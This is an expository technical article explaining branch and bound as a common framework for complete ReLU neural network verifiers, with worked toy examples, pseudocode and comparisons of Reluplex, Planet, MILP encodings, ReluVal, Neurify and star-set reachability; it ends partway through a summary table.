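# Branch and bound as a common framework for complete neural network verifiers

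## The verification problem and the relaxation of a ReLU network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. Testing can find a network's mistakes but usually can't rule them out, because most networks take vectors of real numbers as input and no finite set of tests covers them all. A verifier takes the network's weights, a region of possible inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds at every point in the region. Such proofs matter most where one wrong output could do serious harm. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

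Given enough time, a complete verifier answers every such question with either a proof or an input that breaks the property. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, a method from mathematical optimisation that divides a problem into parts and discards each part once a quickly computed bound settles it. The bound comes from a relaxation, an easier problem whose solutions include every behaviour of the network.

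The networks considered here are feed-forward. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Even tiny networks of this kind can be hard to understand. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives one with three ReLUs and weights of 1, −1 and 0 that computes the maximum of its two inputs. He then replaces the weights with values such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. The new network outputs 3.049 at (3, 2) and 9.026 at (4, 9), but it is much less clear what function it computes.

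### The property as a positive output

A verification problem consists of a network N, a bounded region C of inputs and a property P of the output. The question is whether P(N(x)) holds for every x in C. Local robustness is the standard example. For an image that the network classifies correctly, C contains every image whose pixels each differ from it by at most ε, and P is the condition that the correct label scores higher than every other label. Proving that P holds on C rules out any adversarial example (a slightly altered input that changes the classification) within that distance.

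Properties come in many shapes, and a separate procedure for each would be a nuisance. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, fold the property into the network instead. If P is a single linear inequality w·y > b on the output vector y, they append a final layer that computes w·y − b. If P joins several inequalities with "and", they take the minimum of the corresponding differences, and for "or" they take the maximum. The result is still a ReLU network, because max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t). With three labels, the first of them correct, robustness means y1 > y2 and y1 > y3, and so

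f = min(y1 − y2, y1 − y3) = y1 − y3 − ReLU(y2 − y3).

Here the rewriting costs one extra ReLU.

The enlarged network has a single output f, and the property holds exactly when f(x) > 0 for every x in C. If C is closed and bounded, f has a minimum on it, so the property holds exactly when that minimum is positive. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, describes the minimum, when positive, as the margin by which the network satisfies the property. A verifier can settle the question without computing the minimum exactly, either by proving that it is positive or by finding a counterexample, an input x in C with f(x) ≤ 0.

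None of this makes the problem easier to solve, as Bunel's group concede in both papers. But it lets one procedure handle properties with several "or" clauses, which earlier work had to break up into separate queries.

### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) allows a verifier to answer "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and the property fails whenever the answer is "violated". The survey lists termination, meaning the procedure always finishes in finitely many steps, as a separate requirement.

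Papers use "sound" in different ways. Bunel and colleagues call a method unsound if it can only refute some of the false properties, as is the case for a search for adversarial examples. The same search is sound by the survey's definition, because it never answers "holds". Definitions of completeness differ less. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) requires a complete verifier to give a definite yes or no on any problem instance, given unlimited time. An incomplete verifier typically computes a lower bound on the minimum of f and answers "holds" if the bound is positive and "unknown" otherwise. It is sound and usually fast, but it fails to prove some true properties.

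Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region is NP-complete, and computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm solves all instances of such a problem in polynomial time. Deciding whether the property holds everywhere in the region is coNP-complete, and so no easier. The problem seems to stay hard even for small, simple networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove hardness for networks with just one layer and a single output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove it for two-layer networks with one output and for every input region that contains an open set. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem stays NP-complete when no layer is wider than four neurons. These results all concern worst cases,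 and a particular trained network may be far easier to verify than its size suggests.

### The two phases of a ReLU

The problem is difficult only because of the ReLUs. The value that enters a neuron is called its pre-activation. When the pre-activation is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs its input. When it is negative, the ReLU is inactive and outputs zero. At zero, both rules give the same output. Once the phase of every ReLU, active or inactive, is fixed, the network is a linear function on the set of inputs that produce those phases.

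A network with two inputs is enough to see this, and everything about it can be checked by hand:

f(x1, x2) = c + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), for −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.

The constant c sets how easy the property f > 0 is to satisfy. The two pre-activations are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and the outputs of their ReLUs are h1 and h2. A strictly layered network cannot pass the bare term x1 around the ReLU layer, but a third neuron can carry it. On the square, x1 + 2 lies between 1 and 3, so ReLU(x1 + 2) equals x1 + 2, and the output layer can subtract the 2. This neuron is always active and adds no difficulty, so it can be left out of the formulas.

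Two ReLUs allow four combinations of phases, and each one gives a linear formula for f on its own quarter of the square:

| Active ReLUs | Inputs | f |
|---|---|---|
| both | x1 ≥ \|x2\| | c − x1 |
| first only | x2 ≥ \|x1\| | c − x2 |
| second only | −x2 ≥ \|x1\| | c + x2 |
| neither | −x1 ≥ \|x2\| | c + x1 |

In every row, f = c − max(|x1|, |x2|), so this formula holds on the whole square. Its graph is a pyramid with its tip at height c above the origin, sloping down to height c − 1 along the entire edge of the square. The true minimum is therefore c − 1, and the property f > 0 holds exactly when c > 1.

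The same calculation works as an algorithm for any ReLU network, because minimising f for one fixed combination of phases is a linear program. A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest (or largest) value of a linear function of several variables that satisfy given linear equations and inequalities. Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, but *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) notes that the simplex algorithm is often faster in practice, despite its exponential worst-case running time.

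Sälzer and Lange use this observation to repair the original proof that the problem lies in NP. The proof needs a certificate that a counterexample exists, which must be short and quick to check. Katz and colleagues proposed an input vector, but inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not show that a short one always suffices. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of phases, which is always short and can be checked with one linear program. The same observation implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

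A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so listing every combination is infeasible, and verifiers work with bounds instead.

### Bounds by interval arithmetic

The input region often determines the phase of a neuron. Verifiers check this by computing pre-activation bounds, numbers l and u such that the pre-activation z satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases it is linear over the region and needs no relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, and the bounds do not determine its phase.

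Interval arithmetic is the way to get such bounds with the least computation. It computes an interval for every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. The smallest possible value of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight; the largest uses the opposite ends. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, write this rule in matrix form. If the vector v lies between l and u in every coordinate, then Wv + b lies within |W|(u − l)/2 of the centre W(l + u)/2 + b, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

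In the example, both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable and both outputs lie in [0, 2]. These ranges allow f to be as low as c − 1 − 2 − 2 = c − 5, but its true minimum is c − 1.

The interval bound of c − 5 is four units too low because interval arithmetic keeps the range of each quantity but drops the fact that the same x1 feeds all three terms. Reaching c − 5 would require x1 = −1 while both ReLUs output 2, but two outputs of 2 require x1 = 2, which is outside the square. The pre-activation bounds are exact here, since z1 reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1) and −2 at the opposite corner, so they do not cause the gap.

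### The triangle relaxation

A better bound keeps the linear relations between quantities and gives ground only at the unstable ReLUs. Ehlers replaces the equation h = ReLU(z) at each unstable neuron with three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Plotted with z on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical axis, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU, and the upper side joins the graph's end points. The triangle is the convex hull of the graph between l and u, so no smaller convex region contains every pair (z, ReLU(z)). It is the tightest relaxation of a single neuron only in this sense, because *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a stronger relaxation that still handles neurons one at a time.

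Everything in the problem is now linear, so one linear program finds the minimum. For the example it has four variables, x1, x2, h1 and h2. It minimises c + x1 − h1 − h2 subject to the limits of the square and three inequalities for each ReLU. No solver is necessary. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper side of each triangle is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper sides gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2,

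because z1 + z2 = 2·x1. Hence f ≥ c + x1 − (x1 + 2) = c − 2.

The relaxed problem reaches this value at every point of the square when both outputs lie on the upper sides of their triangles. At the origin, for instance, the triangles permit h1 = h2 = 1, while the real neurons both output 0. The true f has its largest value, c, at the origin, but the relaxation allows c − 2 there.

Three units of the interval bound's error are gone, then, and one remains.

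Bunel and colleagues illustrate their paper with the toy network y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), where both inputs lie between −2 and 2 and the property to prove is y > −5. The triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum here. Its upper bounds on the two ReLU outputs add up to h1 + h2 ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, which proves the property without any branching. (The paper gives −3 as the refined lower bound, which cannot be right because the network outputs −4 at the input (2, 2), but the property still holds.) Because one relaxation settles this example completely, it is of little use for studying what to do when the relaxation fails.

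### What a negative bound leaves open

Every input to the real network, together with the neuron values it produces, is a feasible point of the relaxed problem, so the relaxed minimum can never exceed the true one. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the true minimum is positive too, and the property is proved. If the relaxed minimum is zero or negative, the property may still hold, because the relaxed problem may reach its minimum at values that no input produces.

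Varying c in the example shows all the cases:

| c | True minimum | Triangle bound | Interval bound | Property f > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −4.1 | false |
| 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −3.3 | true |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | true |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | true |

At c = 5.5 even interval arithmetic proves the property, and at c = 2.5 the triangle relaxation does. At c = 1.7 the property still holds with a margin of 0.7, but the triangle bound is −0.3, so this bound cannot prove it. The size of a negative bound doesn't determine whether the property holds. The function 0.7 + x1, which contains no ReLU, has the same relaxed minimum of −0.3 on the square, but there the relaxation is exact and the property fails at x1 = −1.

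The verifier can at least run the real network on the input that minimises the relaxed problem. If the output is zero or below, that input is a counterexample. Otherwise the property remains undecided. When c = 0.9, every point of the square minimises the relaxed problem, so the result depends on which one the solver returns. The point (1, 0) is a counterexample, because f is −0.1 there, but f is 0.9 at the origin, so a solver that returns the origin does not reveal that the property is false.

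Another network that computes the same f can have a tighter relaxation on a fixed region. When c = 1.7, for example, f equals 0.7 + ReLU(f − 0.7) on the square, and since a ReLU's output is never negative, the rewritten network has a lower bound of exactly 0.7. However, writing it this way requires already knowing the minimum. Rewriting the network is not a general remedy, even for very simple functions. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) so that the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every box of inputs.

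Larger networks show a similar gap. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to solve relaxed problems of this kind to optimality for networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR. They wanted to find out how much of the gap between fast relaxed verifiers and PGD, a gradient-based search for adversarial examples, came from solving the relaxation only approximately. The exact solutions barely improved on the fast verifiers, which suggests that the relaxation itself limits these verifiers and that more computing time on the same linear program would not remove the limit.

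The triangle itself can be tightened. Its error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the upper side is at −ul/(u − l). This error is 1 for each neuron of the example. It would be 1/2 if the pre-activation bounds were −1 and 1, and it vanishes once the phase is known. Neither improvement is possible over the whole square, because the bounds −2 and 2 are exact and both phases occur, but restricting the problem to a well-chosen part makes one or the other possible.

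## The branch-and-bound algorithm

In the example with c = 1.7 the property holds, but the triangle relaxation over the whole square gives a lower bound of −0.3. Cut the square along the line x1 = 0. In the right half both pre-activations lie in [−1, 2] instead of [−2, 2], so the upper side of each triangle becomes h ≤ 2(z + 1)/3. Adding the two upper sides gives h1 + h2 ≤ 4(x1 + 1)/3, and hence

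f ≥ 1.7 + x1 − 4(x1 + 1)/3 = 1.7 − 4/3 − x1/3 ≥ 1.7 − 5/3 ≈ 0.033.

In the left half the pre-activations lie in [−2, 1], and the same steps give the same bound. Since f is positive on both halves, it is positive on the square.

Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary, each time splitting a problem (branching) and computing a lower bound on f for each part (bounding). The subproblems form a tree whose root is the original problem and whose leaves are the subproblems not yet split.

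### Origins in integer programming

Branch and bound comes from integer programming, where some variables of a linear program may take only whole values. Land and Doig (1960), in *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems*, first drop the whole-number condition and solve the linear program that remains. If one of the restricted variables comes out at 2.4, they create a separate subproblem for each whole value it could take. They abandon a subproblem once its linear program shows that no solution there can beat the best whole-number solution found so far.

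Cook (2012), in *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound*, finds two sources earlier than Land and Doig's algorithm: a 1957 paper by Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, and Willard Eastman's 1958 thesis, which includes an algorithm for the travelling salesman problem. The name "branch and bound" dates from 1963. Land and Doig worked on desk calculators, without access to a computer. *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* (2023) describes their algorithm as still the only available method for general mixed integer linear programs.

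For a neural network, the algorithm branches on an unstable ReLU instead of a fractional variable, and each branch fixes the ReLU to one of its two phases instead of fixing the variable to an integer value.

### The list, the split and the two bounds

In *A Unified View*, Bunel and colleagues stated the algorithm for networks with parts of the input region as subproblems. In their 2020 paper, Bunel and colleagues also let a subproblem fix the phase of a ReLU. Otherwise the two versions agree:

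```
minimise(f, C, tol):
    ub = +infinity
    lb = -infinity
    open = [(lb, C)]
    while ub - lb > tol:
        P = pick_out(open)              # removes P from the list
        for Q in split(P):
            u = upper_bound(f, Q)
            l = lower_bound(f, Q)
            if u < ub:
                ub = u
                drop entries of open whose bound exceeds ub
            if l < ub:
                add (l, Q) to open
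        lb = smallest bound in open     # +infinity if open is empty
    return ub
```

The list `open` holds each subproblem that may still contain an output below the best one found, along with its lower bound. The number `ub` is the smallest upper bound found so far.

The function `pick_out` chooses the next subproblem, and Bunel's group take the one with the smallest lower bound. The function `split` divides a subproblem into parts that together make up the whole. To get a lower bound for a part, they minimise a relaxation over it. An upper bound is much easier to find and takes only one run of the network, because the output at any input in the part is at least the minimum over that part. They try random inputs, or the input that minimises the relaxation.

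The algorithm prunes with the test `l < ub`. If a part's lower bound `l` is at least `ub`, the part contains no output lower than the best one found so far, so the algorithm doesn't add it to the list. Whenever `ub` falls, the algorithm also removes any parts on the list that now fail the test. It can ignore pruned parts when computing `lb` because every output in them is at least `ub`.

The published version unnecessarily splits the original problem before computing any bound on it. At c = 2.5, it would solve two relaxations, although a single relaxation of the square proves the property. The algorithms in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) avoid this by computing the bound when they take a subproblem off the list.

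### Finding the minimum or only its sign

The algorithm above is the optimisation version. It returns an output within `tol` of the true minimum. Verification only needs the sign of that minimum, and Bunel's group obtain a decision version by setting `ub` to 0 at the start and stopping at the first negative output. With the bound computed at the moment of picking, it reads:

```
decide(f, C):
    open = [C]
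    while open is not empty:
        P = pick_out(open)
        if lower_bound(f, P) > 0:
            continue                    # prune P
        x = some input in P
        if f(x) <= 0:
            return "violated", x
        add the parts of split(P) to open
    return "verified"
```

Starting the optimisation version with `ub` = 0 would discard a part whose lower bound is exactly 0 and pass over an input whose output is exactly 0. This is correct for a property of the form f ≥ 0, but f > 0 requires the tests written here.

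At c = 1.7, the decision version finishes after the cut along x1 = 0. At that point the optimisation version has at best `ub` = 0.7 and `lb` ≈ 0.033, and with a tolerance of 0.01 it must continue until `lb` reaches 0.69. Cutting both halves again along x2 = 0 raises `lb` only to 0.2. The extra work is needed to compute the exact margin, but not to answer the verification question.

The same saving applies to other properties. When a property is true, `ub` in the optimisation version never falls below the margin, which is positive. The decision version therefore prunes every part that the optimisation version would, as well as those whose lower bound lies between 0 and `ub`. When a property is false, the decision version stops at the first counterexample. At c = 0.9, for example, it stops once it finds that the input (1, 0) gives −0.1, whereas the optimisation version still has to prove that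 no output lies much below −0.1.

The bounding step also takes less computation in the decision version. Bunel's group point out that, instead of computing a lower bound, a solver can check whether the relaxed problem still has a solution when the output must be at most zero. It can often do this without finding the minimum.

The optimisation version can also stop before it determines the sign of the minimum. At c = 1.005 the margin is 0.005, and with a tolerance of 0.01 the loop may end with `ub` = 0.005 and `lb` = −0.004.

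A verifier can find a counterexample sooner by running the network on individual inputs. The algorithm published by Boetius's group answers "violated" only when an upper bound on f over a whole part is negative, which means every input in the part is a counterexample. At c = 0.9 the output is negative only in a band 0.1 wide along the edge of the square. Their test cannot succeed until branching produces a part that lies entirely inside this band, while running the network on one input from the band ends the search at once.

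### Two conditions for a correct "verified"

A "violated" answer is easy to check by running the network on the input that comes with it. This check is worth making because, according to Bunel's group, a direct encoding of the problem in the commercial solver Gurobi produced several incorrect counterexamples.

A "verified" answer is sound if the leaves of the tree together cover the region C and the real network's output never goes below a leaf's lower bound on that leaf. Any x in C then lies in some leaf, and f(x) is at least that leaf's bound, which is positive because the algorithm pruned the leaf. Ugare's group prove the covering condition for trees of phase splits, with a lemma that the property holds on the original region exactly when it holds on all the leaves.

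This argument holds for any choice of splits, relaxation and search order. Splitting the square at x1 = 0.999 would be a poor choice, but the verifier would still be sound. Using interval arithmetic instead of the triangle relaxation would require more splits, and the order affects how soon the search reaches a counterexample. Bad choices can also prevent a verifier from ever finishing. If the splits never tighten the bounds, the list never empties and the verifier returns no answer, though it still never returns a false one.

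Bunel's group also require that the parts of a split do not overlap. The algorithm is correct without this condition, and overlap only makes it repeat some work. Their own phase split violates the condition, because a pre-activation of exactly zero belongs to both parts.

Both conditions appear in Markowitz and Manne's paper, which Cook calls more a flexible proof system than an algorithm. At each step they keep a best guess and a collection of sets that, together with the guess, must contain an optimal solution. Each set has a relaxation that contains it. Their covering condition is slightly weaker than the one for verification, since an optimiser may discard feasible points as long as an optimal one remains.

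An independent program can check the same conditions. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) proposes a proof tree whose internal nodes record the splits and whose leaves each contain a proof that no counterexample exists there. According to Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, the checker must confirm that every split is correct and every leaf's proof is valid. A leaf's proof is a list of multipliers for its linear constraints. For the right half of the example, multiplying the two upper sides by 1 and the constraint x1 ≤ 1 by 1/3, then adding the results, gives f ≥ 1.7 − 5/3. The checker must also confirm the pre-activation bounds −1 and 2 used to construct the triangles, which need their own proofs. Such proofs get very large, and Isac's group cut their size by 37 to 82 per cent on average by removing unneeded steps.

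Checking is useful because rounding and programming errors can make a verifier break the validity condition. Most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, and rounding can turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems with hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

### Enumeration and single relaxations

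A verifier that only branches solves one linear program for each phase pattern, and when the property holds, it can't skip any of them. Using a single relaxation amounts to bounding a tree that has only a root, so the verifier can't continue if that bound leaves the property undecided.

Branch and bound can discard many phase patterns with one bound. In a network with n unstable ReLUs, a subproblem that fixes k of them covers up to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ patterns, and a positive lower bound proves the property for all of them. In an example from Ugare et al. with four ReLUs, the verifier proves a property with nine bounds, while splitting every ReLU would produce 16 leaves.

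That advantage disappears if pruning comes too late. A verifier that splits only on phases and prunes nothing before the leaves computes a bound at every node, up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 in total, almost twice as many as enumeration. In the running example at c = 1.7, fixing the phase of the first neuron leaves the bound at −0.3 in both subproblems. The relaxed problem reaches this value at (1, 1) when the neuron is active and at (−1, −1) when it is inactive. The bound rises to 0.7 only when the second neuron is fixed as well. The verifier therefore solves seven linear programs, while enumeration needs four and the cut along x1 = 0 needs three, including the one at the root.

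### Tree size and time per node

The running time of a search is the number of nodes multiplied by the average time per node. Ugare's group derive a more detailed formula under the simplifying assumption that each bound takes a constant time t_A and each choice of split a constant time t_H. If every split produces two parts, a finished tree with N nodes has (N − 1)/2 splits, and the time is

N · t_A + (N − 1)/2 · t_H.

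Choosing a split usually takes far less time than computing a bound, so N · t_A is a good approximation.

Running time is the number of bounds computed times the average time per bound, so a speed-up can come from either factor. The tool IVAN verifies a slightly changed network by reusing the search tree from the original. On one problem this cut the time from 75.54 to 1.73 seconds, a factor of 43. The number of bounds fell from 345 to 14, a factor of about 25, and the rest of the speed-up came from less time per bound. On a group of five harder problems, the number of bounds fell from 401 to 118 and the time from 130.6 to 40.26 seconds. The time per bound stayed at about a third of a second, so nearly all of the speed-up came from the smaller tree.

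Reducing one of these factors usually increases the other. A tighter relaxation prunes earlier but takes longer to solve. If it takes ten times as long per node, it is worth using only if it makes the tree more than ten times smaller. That can happen, because a tree that splits everywhere doubles in width at each level, so pruning four levels earlier removes about fifteen-sixteenths of it. But on a large network, even a moderately tight bound can take too long to compute. Solving one linear program took more than two seconds on a network of 4,804 ReLUs that Bunel's group tested, so a one-hour limit allowed fewer than 1,800 nodes.

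Current verifiers reduce the time per node by handling many subproblems at once. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) gives a loop that takes a batch of subproblems off the list, splits each in two and bounds all the parts together, until the list is empty or time runs out. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that bound propagation suits parallel work and runs efficiently on graphics processors. Processing a batch takes much less time than processing the same subproblems one by one, so a verifier can use looser bounds and explore a larger tree.

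## Existing verifiers read as branch and bound

Researchers from different fields developed several complete verifiers before anyone described them as branch and bound. Some wrote about satisfying assignments, others about integer variables or reachable sets. In *A Unified View*, Bunel and colleagues argue that the best verifiers of the time are special cases of branch and bound, and they work this out for Reluplex and Planet. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues extended this interpretation to other verifiers, including ReluVal and Neurify.

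The argument has three premises about a complete verifier:

1. It keeps a set of cases that together cover every possible counterexample.
2. It rejects a case by showing that a relaxation of the case contains no counterexample.
3. Splitting a case often enough makes its relaxation exact, so the verifier eventually settles every case.

A verifier that meets all three conditions branches, bounds and prunes, even if its paper uses other names for these steps. A full description only needs to add how it splits, which relaxation it uses, the order in which it processes cases and how it searches for counterexamples.

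### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz's group ran on the ACAS Xu networks, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Such a solver looks for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic, or proves that none exist. In verification, the formula describes a counterexample, so it includes the constraint f ≤ 0, and the property holds if the formula is unsatisfiable.

Reluplex treats the pre-activation z and the output h of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Using the simplex algorithm, it first changes values until all the linear constraints hold. Then it picks a ReLU where h differs from ReLU(z) and repairs it by changing one of the two, which may break a linear constraint again. Here is one possible run on the example with c = 0.9, where the property is false:

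| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Raise h1 until f = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the first ReLU by raising z1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair it again by lowering h1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the third row z1 can only rise if x1 rises too, and h1 then has to grow to keep f at 0. In the last row h2 makes up for the drop in h1, and this happens to satisfy the second ReLU as well. The run reaches a counterexample, the input (0.9, 0), without any split.

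Repairs can also go on for ever. Reluplex therefore counts the operations it spends on each ReLU and splits on its phase when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. (The run above spends four on the first ReLU: two changes of value, and two rearrangements of the equations to permit them.)

Bunel and colleagues read the repairs as the search for a counterexample and the splits as ordinary phase splits. The order of the cases is up to the solver's SMT core, which as far as they know gives no case priority. For the bound they point to the linear constraints that Reluplex keeps at an unstable ReLU:

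h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u.

The flat limit h ≤ u replaces the sloping upper side of the triangle, so this relaxation is weaker than Planet's. At c = 1.7 it allows x1 = −1 with both outputs at 2, which makes f = −3.3. That bound is no better than the one from interval arithmetic, while the triangle relaxation gives −0.3.

This comparison makes Reluplex look worse than it is, because Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables and can use the assumption f ≤ 0 to do so. Take c = 1.7 and split on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is inactive, f = 1.7 + x1 − h2, so f ≤ 0 requires h2 ≥ 1.7 + x1 ≥ 0.7. The second ReLU must then be active, so h2 = x1 − x2 and f = 1.7 + x2 ≥ 0.7, which contradicts the assumption. If the first ReLU is active, f = 1.7 − x2 − h2, so f ≤ 0 again requires h2 ≥ 0.7. The second ReLU must again be active, so f = 1.7 − x1 ≥ 0.7, which is also a contradiction. One split therefore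 proves the property, while a verifier that uses the triangle relaxation but never tightens its bounds needs three splits and seven linear programs.

The ACAS Xu experiments suggest that tightening matters on real networks too. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs fixed the phases of all the others. One property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks with 1,522,384 splits, about 37,000 per network, and ran out of time on four more. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47, in networks with 300 ReLUs. For a property about an aircraft directly ahead, Reluplex needed about 570 splits per network and an average maximum depth of 21. The premise about rejection therefore holds here, since Reluplex discards most cases long before it has fixed every phase by splitting.

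### Planet and integer programming

Ehlers introduced the triangle relaxation for Planet, which is also based on satisfiability solving but searches for phases instead of values. As Bunel and colleagues describe it, Planet fixes one ReLU after another and checks after each decision whether the relaxed problem still has a solution. If not, it rejects every case that contains the decisions so far. It has no rule for choosing a promising ReLU, and it reports a counterexample only once it has assigned a phase to every ReLU. At c = 0.9, Planet would have to fix both phases to find the counterexample that Reluplex found with two repairs.

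Another way to search for phases is to hand the problem to a general solver for mixed integer linear programs (MILPs). The encoding adds a variable δ for each unstable ReLU, which may only be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 0 these constraints force h = 0 and z ≤ 0, and with δ = 1 they force h = z and z ≥ 0. The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, where l = −2 and u = 2, the last two constraints become h ≤ 2δ and h ≤ z + 2 − 2δ. Adding them removes δ and gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the upper side of the triangle. The same elimination works whenever l < 0 < u, so the solver automatically starts from the triangle relaxation. At c = 1.7 its first bound is −0.3. If the solver reaches this bound at the origin, both δ's equal 1/2, and branching on either is a phase split.

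MILP solvers are the easiest verifiers to read as branch and bound because they use it by design, but they aren't designed for neural networks. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi answered three in about a second and timed out on the other five. Its logs showed that it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting and timed out whenever it couldn't. Reluplex answered all eight in between 2 and 93 seconds. Of four general SMT solvers, two answered two queries each and the others answered none. All eight queries had solutions, however, so the comparison measures how quickly a tool finds an input with a given output, not how quickly it proves that no such input exists.

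### ReluVal and Neurify

ReluVal splits the input region, using the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs to choose which coordinate to split. It bounds each box by symbolic interval propagation, which carries linear formulas in the inputs through the network instead of numeric intervals. For example, on the box where x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], both pre-activations lie in [0, 1.5]. At c = 1.7, interval arithmetic therefore gives a lower bound of 1.7 + 0.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.8. Symbolic propagation keeps the formulas h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, whose sum is 2·x1, and finds f = 1.7 − x1 ≥ 0.7.

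Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, also uses gradients to choose its splits, but it splits on the phases of ReLUs. It uses a linear-programming solver to compute the bound. According to Bunel and colleagues, both tools enumerate their subproblems in no particular order.

Input splitting doesn't quite fit the premise about exactness. Every subdivision of the square includes a box that the line x1 + x2 = 0 passes through, and such a box has an unstable neuron however small it is. The relaxation there never becomes exact, but it gets closer as the box shrinks, which is enough when the property holds with a positive margin. For ReluVal, the premise should therefore be that splitting makes the bounds as accurate as necessary.

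### Exact reachability with star sets

Reachability methods compute the set of outputs a network can produce and then check whether it contains a forbidden one. Several tools represent these sets as star sets, which consist of a centre, basis vectors and linear constraints on the coefficients of those vectors. Multiplying by a weight matrix and adding a bias turns one star set exactly into another. If the input z to a ReLU takes both signs on the set, the ReLU does not do this, so the exact method splits the set along z = 0, keeps the part with z ≥ 0 unchanged and sets that coordinate to zero in the other part.

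In the example, the method starts with the whole square. The first ReLU cuts it along x1 + x2 = 0, and the second cuts both halves along x1 − x2 = 0. This gives the four quarters in the table of phases, and on each of them f is linear with a minimum of c − 1. All the splits are phase splits, made in the order of the neurons in the network. The method never creates an empty case, because it cuts a set only when the ReLU's input takes both signs on it. A verifier that splits on phases using loose pre-activation bounds can create empty cases.

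Exact reachability can also find every counterexample, not just determine whether one exists. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set, according to its description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the annual contest between verifiers. At c = 0.9, that set would be the band of width 0.1 along the edge of the square, in four pieces.

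The table lists the parts of each method.

| Verifier | Split | Bound | Order of cases | Search for a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Phase of a ReLU it has repaired too often | Linear constraints with h ≤ u, plus tightened limits | Left to the SMT core | Repairs to the values |
| Planet | Phase, with no preference between ReLUs | Triangle relaxation | Plain enumeration | None until every phase is fixed |
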